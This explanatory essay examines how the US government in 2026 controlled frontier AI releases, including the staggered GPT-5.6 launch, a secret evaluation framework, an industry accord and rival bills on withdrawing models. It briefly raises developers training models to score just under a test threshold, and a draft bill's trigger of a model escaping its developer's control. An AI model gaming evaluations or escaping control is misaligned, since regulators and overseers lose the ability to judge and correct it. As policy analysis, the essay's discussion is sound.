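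Other parts of the order are meant to widen access. Officials must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate how software vulnerabilities are found and how patches are distributed. Project Glasswing's discoveries had piled up at the patch distribution stage.

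### GPT-5.6 and its first twenty customers

On 26 June OpenAI announced three models: Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. At the government's request, it first offered all three only to a small group of partners. OpenAI had been briefing officials for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the launch. But it had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the first group to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI submitted names and officials responded. OpenAI did not publish the list.

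OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox web browsers, it found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI rated it below "Critical" for hacking.

The case for holding back Terra was weaker. Overall, it performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on public sale, and its main attraction was that it cost half as much. However, OpenAI reported that all three models became much better at hacking when they had more time to reason, so officials had some reason to be cautious about the cheaper ones.

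OpenAI objected to the process in the same announcement. It wrote that such government control should not become "the long-term default", because this kept the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI had agreed because it thought cooperation was the surest way to a wide release within weeks. It called its participation voluntary, and no order compelled it. But two weeks earlier, the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic after its chief executive resisted a request to withdraw Fable. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

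The White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI opened the models to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Holmberg mentions no flaw that the extra testing uncovered, so it is unclear whether the delay made the models safer.

### Delay compared with withdrawal

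When Fable 5 went offline, its customers had to find another model, but GPT-5.6 had almost no customers when it was delayed. The hypothetical hospital company could have kept writing letters with GPT-5.5 and might not have noticed the delay. In the earlier inequality for deciding when withdrawal is worthwhile, the customers' switching cost is zero if nobody has used the model.

Delaying the new model still costs the people who wanted it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 customers would each gain $1,000 a day from it. Holding it back for 13 days costs them $130 million. If a serious incident would do $10 billion of damage, the delay is worthwhile when the extra testing lowers the chance of one by more than 1.3 percentage points. Withdrawing a model that the same 10,000 customers already depended on cost $2.5 billion in the earlier example, so withdrawal would have to lower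 the chance by more than 25 points to be worthwhile.

The case for delay is weaker if every release is delayed, since frontier developers now release new models every few months. Delay also affects organisations unequally. A company among the first 20 could use Sol for up to two weeks before its competitors, while security teams outside the group had to manage with older tools. If open-weight models match a new hacking skill after four months, a 13-day delay takes up about a tenth of the time those teams have to prepare.

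Nor can a short delay replace withdrawal altogether, because a preview with twenty companies may miss rare faults that show only in wider use.

### A framework that few people have read

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design a permanent process, and a White House official said they met the deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so only selected companies would know the terms. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who was allowed to read it.

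There is a reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and the questions might show attackers which skills worried the NSA most. That argument does not justify keeping the procedure secret. Without revealing any test questions, officials could publish how long a review may last, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it.

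The secrecy is hardest on developers outside the selected group. They must decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they may not have seen, and they cannot easily plan a launch around it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported complaints from smaller AI companies and a warning from critics that officials might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Fortune that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that Trump took control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected during the GPT-5.6 preview that officials were choosing customers company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic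 limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

In the same article, the presidential adviser David Sacks traced the government's alarm to Anthropic. He said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and in effect announced that he had built a cyber weapon. Sacks thought there was "some truth" in this. His argument is a fair reply to companies that advertise a model's dangers and then complain when officials believe them, but it is a better reason for a review than for secret rules.

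### What the September Accord leaves to companies

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text. The companies promise to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for hacking and biological and chemical threats. At each company, an internal team must make sure the controls work, outside auditors must check them, and a committee of independent board members must see that the company deals with any problems.

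These commitments affect release only indirectly. An auditor's warning may persuade a board to delay a launch or withdraw a model, but the quoted terms don't require it to do either. They also don't require the company to ask the government before releasing a model, or set a level of danger at which it must take a model offline.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this approach, which the president called "self-policing", with the official scrutiny he ordered in June. The Accord did not repeal the June order, so a developer can still face both. The text also says that "it may make sense to codify" its steps in law eventually.

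The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they also aim to hold the first board reviews of their compliance by then. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the same time. By early December, the United States had a secret review process for models' hacking abilities and public promises about everything else, but no published rule for withdrawing a model.

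### Cryptographic findings that nobody could take back

The June order and GPT-5.6's preview concerned models on their way to customers, but in the autumn a danger arose from models still in testing. Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered, while testing unreleased models, that some of the cryptography securing internet traffic was weaker than people had thought. This cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for an attacker to solve, and the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself.

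On 5 December the companies issued a joint statement about the findings (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used only internally, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

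The statement followed a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The companies and the government agree that the discoveries are not an immediate threat to the public, but they want everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect these standards, which rest on different mathematics.

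The findings are harder to contain than a model or an ordinary software flaw. A provider can switch off a hosted model, and the maker of a faulty program can issue a patch. A method for breaking a cipher may fit into a short document, and fixing the problem means replacing the cipher wherever people use it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to spend several years moving their own systems to new ciphers and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Organisations with less money and fewer engineers will probably take longer, and the method has to stay secret until they finish. Even then, anyone who has stored other people's encrypted messages could use the method to read them.

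Other laboratories now know from the statement that AI can find such weaknesses and that the post-quantum standards are the wrong place to look for them. Saying nothing would have kept this from them, but it would also have left the owners of vulnerable systems with no reason to hurry.

People disagree about whether the research should continue. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend it, but Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) notes that they appeared to be continuing. The companies argue, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months, which supports this argument. But each new finding is another secret to protect, and AI companies and their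 contractors have let secrets leak this year. A pause would leave less for a thief to steal, though defenders would also know less about what to replace first.

### Who should decide, and on what proof

In June, officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable was dangerous, and no law specified who should decide. The main proposals would each give that decision to a different party.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a model | Proof required |
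|---|---|---|
| Export-control order, as in June 2026 | The Commerce Department | None that it must publish |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Licensing | A regulator, before release | The developer shows that the model is safe enough |
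| Developer's choice | The company | Whatever its own policy requires |

An export-control order is fast, as the Fable shutdown showed, and it can rest on evidence that officials cannot share. If a spy reports that a foreign group is using a model to prepare an attack, explaining this to the company might expose the spy. But when the reasons are secret, mistakes are hard to correct and other developers cannot learn which faults to avoid. Without published criteria or an appeal, officials can also more easily punish a company they dislike. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since a court found in August that the government had unlawfully punished it in the Pentagon dispute.

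Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October, only a judge could suspend a model. Judges are used to hearing secret evidence in national security cases, so a hearing need not expose a source. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. On the public evidence, Amazon's finding about Fable would easily have failed this test, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

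The word "imminent" makes early withdrawal hard to justify. An attack already under way might convince a judge, but the best time to withdraw a model is before customers depend on it and before an attacker has what they need. Evidence at that stage usually shows only a probability of harm. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of a $10 billion incident was enough to justify withdrawing a model with 100 customers, yet few people would call that danger imminent. The reported list of dangers also omits chemical weapons, which the Accord includes.

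Under the draft, independent evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department of any imminent danger within 72 hours of completing an assessment. An assessment can take weeks, and the 72 hours would start only when it was finished. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

The bill would also override some state laws. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures by July. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the FRONTIER Act would give the government itself the power to halt the deployment of dangerous models. Trahan wants a civilian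 agency to oversee frontier AI, so that the public can see and question its decisions. Agency oversight would be quicker than going to court and more open than the June order, but a president can influence an agency more easily than a judge.

Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer before release, when a model is easiest to stop. It is particularly attractive for open-weight models, because a regulator cannot withdraw them once they are released. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, welcomed the June order but said voluntary frameworks were not enough. He wanted the government to be able to block releases that posed an unacceptable risk to national security, as CGTN (2026) reported. However, a regulator would have to judge safety with tests that the evaluators themselves consider immature. Large companies could also handle the paperwork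 more easily than small ones.

A ban goes further by forbidding developers to build certain systems at all. This makes most sense for abilities so dangerous that no safeguard or vetting could make them acceptable. It would prevent customers from becoming dependent on these systems and could prevent discoveries like those in cryptography, which a licence covering only release would not have stopped. But legislators would have to define the forbidden abilities before anyone had seen them, and a ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

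Developers are well placed to decide who gets access because they know their models best and can restrict one ability without removing the rest. In September, OpenAI prepared a broad release of Astra but at first limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A judge or an export official would struggle to design such a narrow restriction. But outsiders might not want to rely on developers' decisions, because the companies also have investors to satisfy. According to the same article, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to convince investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were safe.

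None of these arrangements suits every stage of a model's life. Modest evidence should be enough to hold a model back for two weeks, because a mistaken delay does little harm. Cutting off thousands of customers who have used the model for a year should require much stronger evidence, or an emergency that leaves no time to collect it. A law with these standards would give developers a reason to launch early, because officials would need more proof once customers depended on the model. The law could reduce this incentive by requiring a review before launch and by making providers of critical services keep a tested backup.

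### Allies who depend on Washington

All of these American proposals leave the final decision in the United States, though many of the people who would lose access live elsewhere. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the Fable shutdown showed allied countries they could lose a frontier model overnight if the US government wished. The June order lets American officials see covered models first and help choose which partners get access next, but it gives allies no such role. The order appeared on the same day that Anthropic announced it was extending access to Mythos, including to organisations in Europe.

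American officials can reply that the models are built in the United States and that they can't vet foreign users as thoroughly as domestic ones. They had already found a company they suspected of Chinese ties among the foreign organisations with access to Mythos. An ally's carelessness could expose everybody to the same attack.

RUSI does not object to governments examining models. It contrasts the American process with the EU's AI Act, which gives the AI Office published legal powers to demand information from developers and evaluate their models. These powers are more open than a classified threshold, but they do not solve the problem of dependence. The EU can inspect an American model or restrict it in Europe, but inspection does not guarantee that Europeans can keep using it.

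Even cooperation between governments is uncertain. One of Conner's unanswered questions is whether the secret framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK AI Security Institute could lose the early access its tests depend on.

Some countries are looking for alternatives. A group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK plans to help design a British frontier model, and the European Commission has proposed measures to build up Europe's own computing infrastructure. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can remotely delete a copy Singapore has saved, but China's draft export controls could delay the next version. RUSI doubts that any of these efforts will bring full independence.

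Companies have also tried to reassure foreign customers. Microsoft has promised Europeans that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services there. The promise may deter such an order, and a lawsuit may eventually overturn one, but this would not help customers much in the first few weeks. The courts took about six months to rule on the Pentagon's ban on Claude, while the controls on Fable lasted 18 days.
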